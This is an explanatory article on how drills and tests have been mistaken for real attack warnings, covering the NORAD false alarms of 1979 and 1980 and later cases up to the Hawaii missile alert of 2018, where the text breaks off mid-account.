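# Confusion between drills and real alerts in automated military early warning

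## How does a warning chain work, and why are drills run on it?

A military early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects a missile attack and reports it to the people who can order a response. Armed forces also feed simulated attacks into these networks to train crews and check equipment, often on the same machines that would report a real attack. Officers may then mistake a simulated attack for a real one, as happened in November 1979 at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, or they may mistake a real attack for a drill.

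A warning chain is the path from the sensors, through computers, displays and conference calls, to the people who can order a response. The American chain is the best documented, because Congress has investigated it and researchers have obtained many of its papers. Other countries' chains may not resemble it. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe a much simpler system in China, and command hubs close to the political centre in India and Pakistan.

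### From launch to decision

When a missile rises from a silo in Russia, American satellites detect the infrared radiation from its burning motor within minutes of lift-off, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Some minutes later a ground radar, such as one in Greenland, Britain or Alaska, begins to track the missile itself. The military calls this double check "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines as the use of "two independent information sources using different physical principles". It is a strict form of corroboration, meaning agreement from a second source that does not share the first source's inputs or faults.

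The data then has to reach people. According to Hart and Goldwater's report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), most radars in 1980 sent their data only to NORAD's command post under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Computers there analysed it and passed the results to three other posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that centre's alternate in Maryland. But the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watch for missiles from submarines, fed all four posts directly. Duty officers at the three outlying posts therefore had two displays of a submarine attack, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD, and false data that entered at NORAD's computers would appear only on the NORAD display.

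US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which now holds the nuclear mission, splits warning into detection, discrimination and notification. The terms come from a 2011 instruction that Hayes (2026) obtained and annotated in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Detection means picking a launch out of background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens anyone, and notification means sending the result to command centres. STRATCOM treats the rate of wrong reports as adjustable but concedes that it "can never be eliminated". Commanders accept more false reports of short-range missiles in a regional war in exchange for speed, but they want almost no false reports of an attack on North America.

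An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes. Satellites of the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15, by the figures in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A 1975 study by the RAND Corporation, which the National Security Archive (2019) published, put the time from a president's launch decision until American Minuteman missiles reached high altitude at about seven minutes. On those numbers, a government that waits for radar to corroborate the satellites, and wants its own missiles clear before the attack lands, has some eight minutes for the conference calls, the briefing and the choice. Published estimates of the president's own share of the time are of the same order:

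- Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, reckoned on three to seven minutes.
- The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports an estimate of less than ten.
- NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, allows two or three at best, after subtracting the time it takes to establish that the attack is real and to launch.

A submarine can fire from much closer. The coastal radars of the late 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning of such a launch, which the whole chain, including the president, had to share. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to report a missile launch off Oregon. It was a false alarm, but Odom told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s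 “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Submarine missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the chain might work in full only for the first few minutes.

### The ladder of conferences

When a report comes in, staff at the command posts talk to each other. In 1980 they had three kinds of formal conference call, each bringing in more senior people than the one before.

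A missile display conference was a call linking the duty officers at the four posts. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data indicated a threat. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine calls in 1979 for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, the routine calls rose to 2,159, or about twelve a day.

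If he thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which added senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could direct early steps to protect the forces. The next level up was the missile attack conference, which brought in all senior personnel including the president, although according to the National Security Archive (2024), the most senior person on the line decided whether he was needed. As of October 1980, no one had convened a missile attack conference for a real warning. By 2011, STRATCOM was using the names National Event conference and National Threat conference.

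Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and the first half of 1980:

- On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar picked up a rocket body that was falling out of orbit.
- On 9 November 1979 simulated data entered NORAD's computers.
- On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as training, and the projected path of one appeared to reach the United States.
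- On 3 June 1980 a computer chip failed.

The GAO's report to Congress, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), adds a fifth call on 6 June 1980, when the chip failed again. A White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers kept the alarm below the level of such a call, and it is probably more reliable. In both accounts, two of the calls began with exercises, one American and one Soviet.

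### Steps that can be undone

Many of the actions a warning triggers can be reversed. Bomber crews run to their aircraft and start the engines, but can shut them down again. Fighters that take off can land. An airborne command post, a plane from which leaders can direct forces if their headquarters are gone, can taxi or take off and then return. In 1980 SAC's duty officer could send the bomber crews to their aircraft as soon as missiles appeared on his display, without waiting for a conference. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent because aircraft have only minutes to escape, and senior civilian and military leaders must make many more decisions before bombers are sent to attack.

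Reversible steps can continue even after a threat has been ruled out. On 3 June 1980, the threat assessment conference led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. An adversary may also see such steps and respond with its own, which would not be undone by cancelling the original alert. Reporters asked the Pentagon that month whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert on their own warning systems might respond in kind and start a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out, according to the National Security Archive.

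A nuclear missile launch is irreversible. According to NTI, the order goes out within minutes, and no one can countermand it if the alarm turns out to be false. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, assured President Carter in 1980 that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", because people read and judge the data. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less sure, arguing that the same false alerts might have gone worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, thought that the safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, once war plans included launching while enemy missiles were still in flight.

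The danger of a false alarm depends on that option. If a government will not launch until warheads have landed, a false alarm is very unlikely to cause a launch, because no warheads will land. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) advised keeping the ability to launch promptly, arguing that it complicates an enemy's planning. They also advised making nuclear forces and their communications harder to destroy, so that a president would feel less need to launch promptly.

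### Why drills use the live system

A drill is a rehearsal in which people or machines handle a simulated attack. "Exercise" means the same thing but usually refers to a named or foreign manoeuvre. A test runs simulated data to check equipment or software, without training anyone. Drills and tests both put drill data, meaning any simulated attack information, into the warning chain. The live system is the equipment that would report a real attack and pass the report on. A label marks a message or data record as real, drill or test. A leak occurs when drill data reaches the live system or its users without being recognised as drill data.

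A spoken drill warning can differ from a real one only in its opening words. In the 2011 instruction that Hayes annotated, an operator follows a fixed script to announce a launch in a regional theatre by voice. In a drill, he says "exercise, exercise, exercise" before the same script, so a listener who joins a few seconds late may hear what sounds like a real launch report.

One reason to run drills on the real warning chain is that crews and leaders need practice with the procedures and equipment they will actually have. In 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff devised a drill of the missile attack conference, code-named Ivory Item, that ran over the secure telephone circuits. President Carter took part on 6 October. More than twenty people were on the line, most of them strangers to him, and a former aide told the National Security Archive that Carter asked how he could take advice from people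 he did not know. Carter also found the handbook of retaliatory options too complicated and wanted a shorter checklist. Planners had spent years guessing what a president would need to see, and the drill led the Pentagon to simplify the handbook and cut the number of participants. STRATCOM goes further and treats the reliability of command and control as measurable, as Hayes (2026) explains in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. Such a measurement means little if the crews were tested on different equipment from what they would use in a real alert.

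Engineers also want to test software under a realistic load, because a program that runs well on a quiet machine may fail when a mass attack floods it with data. Such a test takes either the live system or a full copy, and NORAD's system in 1981 had 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a functional equivalent of the whole system at another site for $16 million. GAO concluded that false alerts of that type should not recur, since NORAD no longer tested software on the live machines. That reasoning holds for software tests but does not cover drills, whose purpose is to exercise the crews who sit at the live consoles.

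A copy can also fall out of date. Between 1981 and 1983 NORAD planned to replace its message processors, convert its display circuits and install new bypass equipment. If engineers make such a change on only one system, the copy becomes a slightly worse guide to the original. A copy also cannot show whether the lines that would carry a real warning are working. NORAD constantly sent filler messages down those lines so that the other posts could check them.

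Some training equipment can also be used for real warnings. The US military kept four mobile ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan to process satellite warnings of regional missiles. It used a fifth set in Colorado to train new operators, and that set could replace a damaged station.

### Two ways to be wrong

A warning officer faces either a drill or an attack, and can treat it as either.

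| What is happening | Treated as a drill | Treated as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | Correct: crews practise and forces stay put | False alarm: forces react to an attack that does not exist |
| Attack | Missed attack: forces lose the minutes they had | Correct: leaders can protect forces and decide |

A false alarm at least scrambles crews and aircraft and reduces public trust, and at worst it starts a nuclear war that nobody intended. A country that misses an attack loses warning time, and with it the bombers still on the runway, the command posts and perhaps its leaders. In regional warning, STRATCOM uses "false report" for a report that an operator should not have released and "mission failure" for a real launch that the operator did not report.

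Officers who demand more proof before they react will raise fewer false alarms but lose more time in a real attack. Repeated false data can cause the same delay even if the rules don't change. In their review of the June 1980 alerts, Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers for spotting the errors quickly, but asked whether those controllers could have dealt with a real attack while still looking for the source of the bad data.

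### Where the mistake begins

When a country mistakes its own drill data for an attack, the information in the warning chain is false, and the fault lies in how engineers and operators separated it from real data or labelled it. When a country mistakes a foreign exercise for an attack, its sensors may report every aircraft and radio signal correctly, but people misread the intent. The usual example, which historians dispute, is the Soviet reaction to NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983. Labels in a country's own computers can't prevent this mistake, because another country is running the drill. When people mistake a real attack for a drill, the information is true and its most obvious reading is correct, but they attribute the warning to a drill that is under way or expected.

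Sensor errors can cause false alarms even when no drill is running. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered American missile launches that had not happened, apparently because of sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false.

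## What happened at NORAD in November 1979 and June 1980?

The NORAD alarms of 9 November 1979 and June 1980 began in computers, while the satellites and radars were working normally. A test caused the 1979 alarm, and a failed component caused those in June 1980. Later writers have often confused the two episodes, and comparing them makes some of the disputes about 1979 easier to settle.

### Six minutes on 9 November 1979

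The fullest official account is a memorandum from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, to President Carter. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, sent it on to Brzezinski on 21 November. Brown gives intervals but no clock times:

- At the start, a test scenario of a mass missile attack appeared on NORAD's warning display. The computers automatically sent the same warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false, and they began the procedures for a mass attack.
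- Within a minute, officers at SAC and in the Pentagon had noticed things that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's own staff began to notice them at about the same time.
- Meanwhile the duty officer in the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.
- Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference judged the attack to be false.

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off. According to the National Security Archive, neither Carter nor Brown was aboard the command post. Brown does not say exactly when the aircraft left.

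Officers exposed the error by comparing NORAD's display with the sensor data. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A real launch on that scale would have produced hundreds of hot exhaust plumes, but the satellites had detected none, and the radars were tracking no missiles. The lack of detections was meaningful because the satellites, their transmission lines and the radars were all working. SAC and the Pentagon could make the comparison immediately because they received satellite data directly, and the scenario had entered at NORAD's computers, where it could not corrupt that data.

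According to a later National Security Archive headline, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". The number does not necessarily conflict with Brown's, since he counted only submarine missiles, but the reported conclusion contradicts his account. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed the NATO allies, agrees with Brown that all commands had identified the data as false in under six minutes. The headline may simply be missing the word "no".

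Nobody told Carter at the time. When Senator Gary Hart asked why, NORAD officers said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. Carter wrote to Brown that this was a "serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately", according to *National Security Policy*, a State Department collection of declassified papers. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called Brown's memorandum an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and complained that he could not tell from it what had happened.

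### The "wrong tape"

Aaron had a point. Brown wrote of the "inadvertent introduction" of a test scenario but did not say who had introduced it or how. The newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that a NORAD staff member had loaded a training tape by mistake. Later accounts added details. According to UPI (2019), a lieutenant colonel got access to the wrong machine and put a war-games tape into part of Wimex, the military's worldwide command computer network. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that a technician inserted a training tape.

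The National Security Archive calls the story that someone loaded a tape by mistake a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was running on NORAD's new 427M computers to test them, and it "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. The State Department also told the allies that part of a recorded test scenario had gone out by mistake. A recording of a simulated attack therefore did exist, but the official papers do not support the claim that a person loaded it in error.

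NORAD's investigators could not say what had happened. In March 1980 the command's head, Hartinger (1980), reported to the Air Force chief of staff on four months of work by a review board similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents. In tests that ended on 14 February, the board could not replicate "the precise mode of failure" of a machine called the Message Generator Recorder. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

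His letter does not rule out human error, but it is hard to reconcile with confident claims that someone made one. If the board had known that an officer had loaded the wrong tape, it could have reloaded the tape and reproduced the false alarm. In June 1980, Brown implied to Carter that improper test procedures had caused the November alarm, with more certainty than the evidence supported.

This scenario came from a test of computers that were still under development, not from a drill, so stricter rules about which training tapes crews may load would not have stopped it from reaching a live display connected to the test computer. Engineers also cannot easily show that they have fixed a failure they cannot repeat.

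### Test data again in March 1980

Brown told Carter in November that NORAD had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. The remedy was a rule that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and a warning to everyone concerned. Within four months, test data twice entered the system as real data, on consecutive days.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two events. On 5 March, engineers were checking a new Pave Paws radar in the west that was not yet in service. Two simulations ran without trouble, but during the next one the radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and reported it to NORAD. On 6 March, NORAD was testing the links between an early-warning satellite and the command posts. An operator at a ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, which caused test data to be sent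 out as real. The Joint Staff blamed this operator in its draft, while William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, blamed an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, for giving the wrong order.

Neither event led to more than a missile display conference, and no forces reacted. On 6 March the users had three days' notice, test lights were on in NORAD's command post, and an open voice line linked everyone taking part, so they recognised the data at once.

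Those precautions had to catch the error, as the sensors had done in November. False data from a satellite ground station could have reached SAC and the Pentagon on the direct line as well as through NORAD. The two displays that had disagreed in November might then have agreed, leaving only the radar data to contradict them. Eight days after the Australian error, Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November alarm.

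### Zeros and twos in June 1980

The June alarms came from the filler messages NORAD used to check its lines, and involved no attack scenario. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A device called a multiplexer assembled them. In late May, a 46-cent integrated circuit in the multiplexer apparently began to replace some of the zeros with 2s.

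The characters 0 and 2 differ by a single binary digit in the usual computer codes, so a very small fault was enough to turn a report of no missiles into a report of an attack. The 2s appeared at random, in different parts of the message and on different lines, so the command posts saw different attacks. The line check was a kind of test, but it had no label, and only the digits distinguished it from a real warning.

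The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, dates the first failure to 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody acted on it. The next one, on 3 June, lasted half an hour. Hart and Goldwater put its start at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and with Brown's intervals added, the night went roughly as follows:

- **2:26:** SAC's display showed two submarine missiles and soon afterwards 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw nothing. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
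- **2:32:** SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, this time as a report from the northern radars.
- **2:38:** The Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles. The duty officer convened a missile display conference, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles appeared, all marked as having already landed.
- **2:58:** A threat assessment conference, to which the duty officer had upgraded the call, came to an end. SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

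Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer had upgraded the call to end the incident by letting everyone hear that there was no threat. But the call itself set off precautions, including sending up the Pacific Command's airborne command post. In the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, Budura (1980) adds that the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles during the conference. At Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off before a Pentagon watch officer told the crew to hold, according to a fact sheet published by the National Security Archive.

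NORAD's own screen stayed clear throughout the June alarm because its data bypassed the multiplexer. Its staff could not see the false attack because they had no display of what their computers were sending to the other posts. In November, they had seen the false attack and needed sensor data to refute it. The officers who could see the June attack on their screens had good reasons to doubt it: the sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and colleagues elsewhere were reading out different numbers. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that many officers took this alarm less seriously than the one in November.

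The fault returned at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. Hart and Goldwater say that NORAD had put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June to find the error, and that "the mistake was reproduced". SAC was still connected. The software trap NORAD had installed to catch the bad data failed, and crews again ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD reported at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

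In July, however, Brown told Carter that NORAD had "been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests". Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The National Security Archive notes that this conflicts with the Senate report and suggests that later attempts to reproduce the fault may have failed. Brown's statement and the Senate report may also concern different things, since the whole system failed again on 6 June, while Brown was writing about a single circuit. If so, both are true, but the chip was blamed partly by inference. In mid-June, a Pentagon task force thought the chip was the most likely cause but was not certain. Several laboratories then examined the tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled out the tarnish as a cause, but Ford Aerospace still concluded that the chip was to blame.

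### What belongs to November and what to June

| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 6 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of false data | Test scenario | Faulty circuit | Faulty circuit |
| NORAD's own display | Showed an attack | Clear | Clear |
| Bomber crews | No action, according to Brown | Started engines | Started engines |
| President's airborne command post | Took off | Taxied and held | Did not move |
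| Fighters | Ten took off | None took off | None took off |
| Length | Under six minutes to the verdict | 33 minutes to SAC's stand-down | 17 minutes to SAC's stand-down |

The table is relevant to a dispute about how American nuclear forces responded to the November alarm. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any of these forces. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Wright says that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert.

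What Wright describes did happen to the bomber crews seven months later, in June 1980, when the *New York Times* reported that missile crews had also gone to a higher alert. Later accounts have probably moved June's reactions back to November. Brown had an interest in playing the alarm down, and he ended his memorandum with points to stress to Congress, the press and the allies. But the memorandum was a top secret paper for the president, and in it he admitted that the take-off of the fighters and the command post had been a mistake. The official record contains at least one error. The State Department told the allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Scott Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

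The date given for the 3 a.m. telephone call that woke Brzezinski has probably shifted in the same way. Robert Gates, a former member of Carter's National Security Council staff, tells the story in his memoirs and heard it from Brzezinski. Odom called to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates attributes the false alarm to exercise tapes, which suggests November 1979, and in 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to that alarm. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

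The call to Brzezinski fits June better than November. The June alarm ended at about 2:58 a.m. by the reconstruction above and lasted long enough for three calls, while the November alarm was over in six minutes. The numbers on the June displays also went from about 200 to just over 2,000. The National Security Archive records that Odom was on the conference call on 3 June and found it "eerie". According to the first press report of the November alarm, summarised in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), officials had not thought it urgent enough to notify anyone senior. The Archive took this for a deception because it dated the call to November. If the call came in June, the officials may have been telling the truth.

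Gates's account is still a secondhand memory, and some of it may come from Odom's four o'clock call on 3 October 1979. After that call, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that, strictly speaking, the duty officer should have brought him into an emergency conference too.

### What NORAD changed

The remedy for the November 1979 false alarm was a $16 million off-site test facility, electrically and physically separate from the live system, which began operating on 29 September 1980. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months after the alarm.

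June led to a longer list of changes, which Hart and Goldwater and GAO describe:

- New programs traced each message through its preparation and checked that what went out matched what had come in. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender attaches a number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether anything has changed on the way.
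- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to the other posts, and NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning.
- The line check became an ordinary communications test message with no space for numbers of missiles. If a message with such numbers did go out, an alarm sounded in NORAD's command post.
- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before he alerted the bombers.

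Until the repairs were complete, NORAD ran its warnings through a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. The switch bypassed the faulty multiplexer, but NORAD also lost some displays it used to assess an attack in detail.

The June remedies would have done little in November. NORAD's own display showed the false attack, so a second display of outgoing messages would have shown staff the same thing, and a tracing program would have found that the message matched its source. SAC's new rule was more general, because it worked whatever had corrupted NORAD's data, as long as the direct lines carried correct data. Some older weaknesses also remained. According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), the system still used incompatible computers, and its main command centre had yet to receive an uninterruptible power supply.

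### The Soviet protest

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev protested to Carter on 13 November 1979. In the text published by the National Security Archive, he called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wanted such errors excluded, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown, because he wrote that this meant the world could come to "the brink of a precipice" without American leaders knowing.

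American officials read the message in the context of a dispute over missiles in Europe, where NATO was due to decide in December whether to deploy new ones. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the protest as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed. In a memorandum held by the National Security Archive, he asked whether Americans would not be concerned if a similar false alert in the Soviet Union sent a dozen planes into the air.

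In its reply of 4 December, the United States followed Odom's line, calling Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisting that American forces were under reliable control. Moscow answered that it had acted out of "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted polemics. Carter privately agreed with Brezhnev's main concern, that someone should have told Carter at once.

### Did the safeguards work?

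In the memorandum that Odom forwarded in November, Brown found "considerable reassurance" in the way that separate warning paths and sound judgement had contained the error. In his covering note to Carter, Brzezinski summed this up by saying that the system had been "vindicated".

The June false alarms weakened Brown's confidence in the computers but not in the people. He told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that he would reinforce the human safeguards. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one, and he wanted the repairs made with "a minimum of publicity". Hart and Goldwater largely agreed, writing that "in no way" had the June alarms brought the United States close to nuclear war.

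Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), treats the alarms as the kind of accident that complex systems normally produce. He argues that defence officials blamed a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape, and so avoided asking why the system turned such small faults into attack warnings. He says they were reluctant to learn because they had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof".

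Much of the record supports him. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer and been refused. The line check differed from an attack warning by only one digit, and NORAD could not see its own outgoing messages. Brown declared a recurrence impossible in November, but test data got through twice in March. The trap that engineers installed after 3 June failed three days later.

NORAD also had a poor idea of how often such incidents happened. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been only seven false alarms since 1960. Shulman wrote the next year that they were "not a rare occurrence". The two men were probably counting different things. Besides the 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979, Hart and Goldwater counted another 69 in the first half of 1980. NORAD's spokesmen told them that computers or communications equipment sent out false data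 perhaps two or three times a year, but this was an estimate because nobody had kept records before June 1980.

The official investigators were more cautious than Sagan about blaming the organisation. Hart and Goldwater were disturbed that four Air Force commands shared responsibility for missile warning, but they found no evidence that this had contributed to the June alarms. GAO blamed the 427M system's delays of several years on divided management and an order to use standard military computers that did not suit NORAD's work. It attributed the alarms themselves to faulty procedures and too few software checks. The delays and the alarms may still be connected, since NORAD was testing on the live system in 1979 partly because the new one was unfinished and had no test site.

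Brown's best evidence is that officers caught each of these errors within minutes. They could do so because the sensors had detected no missiles. On 15 March 1980, nine days after the error in Australia, the sensors did detect missiles, from the Soviet training launch in the Kuril Islands. Had test data appeared on NORAD's display during that launch, the satellites would have confirmed that missiles were in the air, and officers would have had to argue about how many there were and where they were going. Sagan had this sort of coincidence in mind. The safeguards worked in 1979 and 1980, but only against false alarms that occurred alone and outside a crisis.

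After the June alarms, Odom, who worked in the White House, urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission at once. He argued that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the problems alone, and that critics would not believe an in-house review by Brown. His motives were partly political. He suggested James Schlesinger, a Republican former defence secretary, as chairman, which would also keep Schlesinger out of the public debate that summer. But he also wanted forces and communications that could survive a large attack, so that a president could choose when to respond, rather than having to do so "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

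## In what other ways has a drill or test been taken for the real thing?

Drill data has also misled radar operators, broadcasters, ships' crews and a state emergency agency, and two of these mistakes killed people. The step that failed differed from case to case, but the failures fall into five kinds:

- Missing label: nobody tells the people who handle drill data what it is.
- Contradictory label: one part of a message marks it as a drill and another part marks it as real.
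- Wrong mode: someone leaves a weapon or a transmitter set to live operation during a drill or test.
- Wrong template: an operator picks the ready-made real message instead of the test one.
- Label lost in machine reading: the sender labels the message correctly, but a program further along does not receive the label or does not act on it.

### Missing labels: Moorestown and the Saratoga

When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, its missile-warning radars all faced north. As a stopgap, the Air Force turned three other radars towards Cuba, at Moorestown in New Jersey, Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama. Their operators expected at most five minutes' warning.

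Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, the Moorestown operators were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and told NORAD by voice line that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. All of NORAD went on alert. The predicted time passed without an explosion, and Moorestown then reported what had gone wrong. This account comes from a list of mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which relies mainly on Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*.

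The satellite probably made the tape convincing by putting a real object on the screen at the same time. Two other sources could have exposed the mistake, but the overlapping radars were not operating, and the centre that normally announced passing satellites had other work during the crisis. NORAD received a spoken warning that was not labelled as a test, and could disprove it only by waiting to see whether the predicted explosion happened, which would have been too late in a real attack.

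Two days earlier, the same crew had been shocked to see an unannounced American Titan II missile, which the Air Force had launched from Florida in a routine test. Officers then arranged for the radar sites to be notified of American launches, but the notices did not cover satellites or test tapes.

The official reports on the improvised radars recorded no serious false warnings. Sagan compared those reports with the sites' log books, interviewed people who had served there, and counted at least three false warnings during the crisis (quoted in Kelly, 2012, *The Role of the Morristown NJ Radar Station*). Counts of such incidents that rely on official summaries are therefore probably too low.

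Stopping drills during a crisis is an obvious precaution, but it makes crews more likely to believe a false alarm. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a wrongly wired alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts at that level of readiness, so they believed war had begun. A car from the command centre caught up with them as they started down the runway.

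In October 1992, during a NATO exercise in the Aegean Sea, officers on the American aircraft carrier USS Saratoga decided to rehearse an attack with Sea Sparrow, a short-range ship's missile. They woke the missile crew without notice, and some of the crew never learned that it was a drill. According to the US appeals court ruling in *Aktepe v. United States* (1997), a suit by Turkish sailors, an operator then gave the order to "arm and tune", which the men at the consoles took as an instruction to prepare live missiles. The officers supervising the drill did not know that the phrase meant this, and let the drill continue. Two missiles struck the Turkish destroyer Muavenet and killed five of its crew, including the captain.

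In 1979, NORAD's officers could look for the reported missiles and find that there were none. The Saratoga's crew could not check the same way, because the Muavenet was a real ship and was where their instruments showed it. They could have learned that the attack was simulated only from what their officers said. Those officers could also have noticed the crew's mistake, because the order to arm was spoken aloud, but the two groups had no agreed terms for a live firing.

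### The wrong tape and the wrong mode

On 20 February 1971, NORAD was due to send American radio and television stations a routine test of the Emergency Broadcast System, which the president would have used to address the country in a war. An operator sent the tape for a real emergency instead. Stations interrupted their programmes to wait for a message from the White House, and NORAD corrected the mistake within an hour, according to *The national emergency that wasn’t*, a short account on a broadcasting-history site.

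The false message included that day's correct code word, which stations used to check that an alert was authentic. But a code word shows only that the sender has the authority to send an alert, not that he picked up the right tape. The newspapers' story that someone loaded the wrong tape at NORAD in 1979 describes this earlier mistake much better than the later one.

Taiwan's navy made a similar mistake with a weapon. On 1 July 2016, a petty officer was rehearsing for an inspection on a patrol boat in port, with the missile controls in combat mode instead of training mode. He launched a supersonic anti-ship missile towards the Taiwan Strait, and it went through a Taiwanese fishing boat and killed the captain. The navy said his supervisor had left the control room.

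An operator in Australia also set a switch to the wrong mode in March 1980, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that a general was monitoring that test. Nobody was watching on the patrol boat, and even if someone had been, there was no time to correct a missile already in flight.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

If US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, reported a missile, the civilian Hawaii Emergency Management Agency would sound the sirens and send an alert to every phone, television and radio station in the state. The agency began preparing for a missile attack in April 2017, during tension with North Korea, and by the end of the year it was running regular drills.

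*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the first findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones. A drill began when a supervisor telephoned the watch centre, pretending to be Pacific Command. It ended when a warning officer sent a test message, which was supposed to stop at a federal gateway and not reach the public.

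The state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), reproduced the checklist that officers followed. During a drill they simulated the sirens, the calls to the counties and the closing of the steel doors. The only step marked "actual" was activating the public alert system, so officers practised the most dangerous step on the live system. They had done it 26 times without an accident. But the agency had replaced its alert software only in mid-December, and many of the officers thought their training on the new program was inadequate.

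On 13 January, the midnight shift ran the drill in the early hours without trouble. Its supervisor then decided to run it again without notice at eight o'clock, as the day shift took over, because a handover is a hard time to respond well. The incoming supervisor heard about the plan but thought it was for the departing officers only, and so was not in position to supervise the day shift. By the FCC's times, which differ from Oliveira's by a minute in places, the morning went as follows:

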